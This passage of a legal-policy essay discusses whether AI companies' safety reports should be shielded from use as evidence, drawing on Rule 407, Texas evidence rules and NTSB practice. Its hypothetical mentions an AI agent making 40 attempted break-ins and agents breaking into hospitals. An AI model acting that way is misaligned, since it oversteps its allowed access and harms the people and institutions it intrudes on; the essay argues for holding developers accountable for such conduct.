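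*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safety records can reduce a responsible company's liability. It cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough risk-management records can help a company in court. Dana's records should help her if they show that she fixed the problems she found. Records of 40 attempted break-ins followed by a decision to release the agent unchanged would rightly have the opposite effect.

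Legislators could also protect safety reports the way courts already protect repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer trips on it, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the customer from using the repair to prove the shop was negligent. Without this rule, the shop might leave the step broken until the lawsuit was over. Similarly, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's later decision to cut off internet access during training to prove OpenAI had been negligent in July, but it could mention the decision if OpenAI claimed cutting off access had been impossible.

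The law does not always protect disclosures from use as evidence. Under the Texas Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can use a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect to prove the defect. A new rule could stop plaintiffs from proving recklessness with a safety report filed with a regulator, but let them use the report to prove which model caused the harm. They could still use emails, computer logs and testimony about the same events. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

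A repair makes people safer, but a company can report a danger and then ignore it. If the protection were absolute, Dana could report every month that her agents were breaking into hospitals, keep selling them unchanged, and stop the jury from seeing the best evidence against her. A company should therefore lose the protection if it fails to act on its report within a reasonable time.
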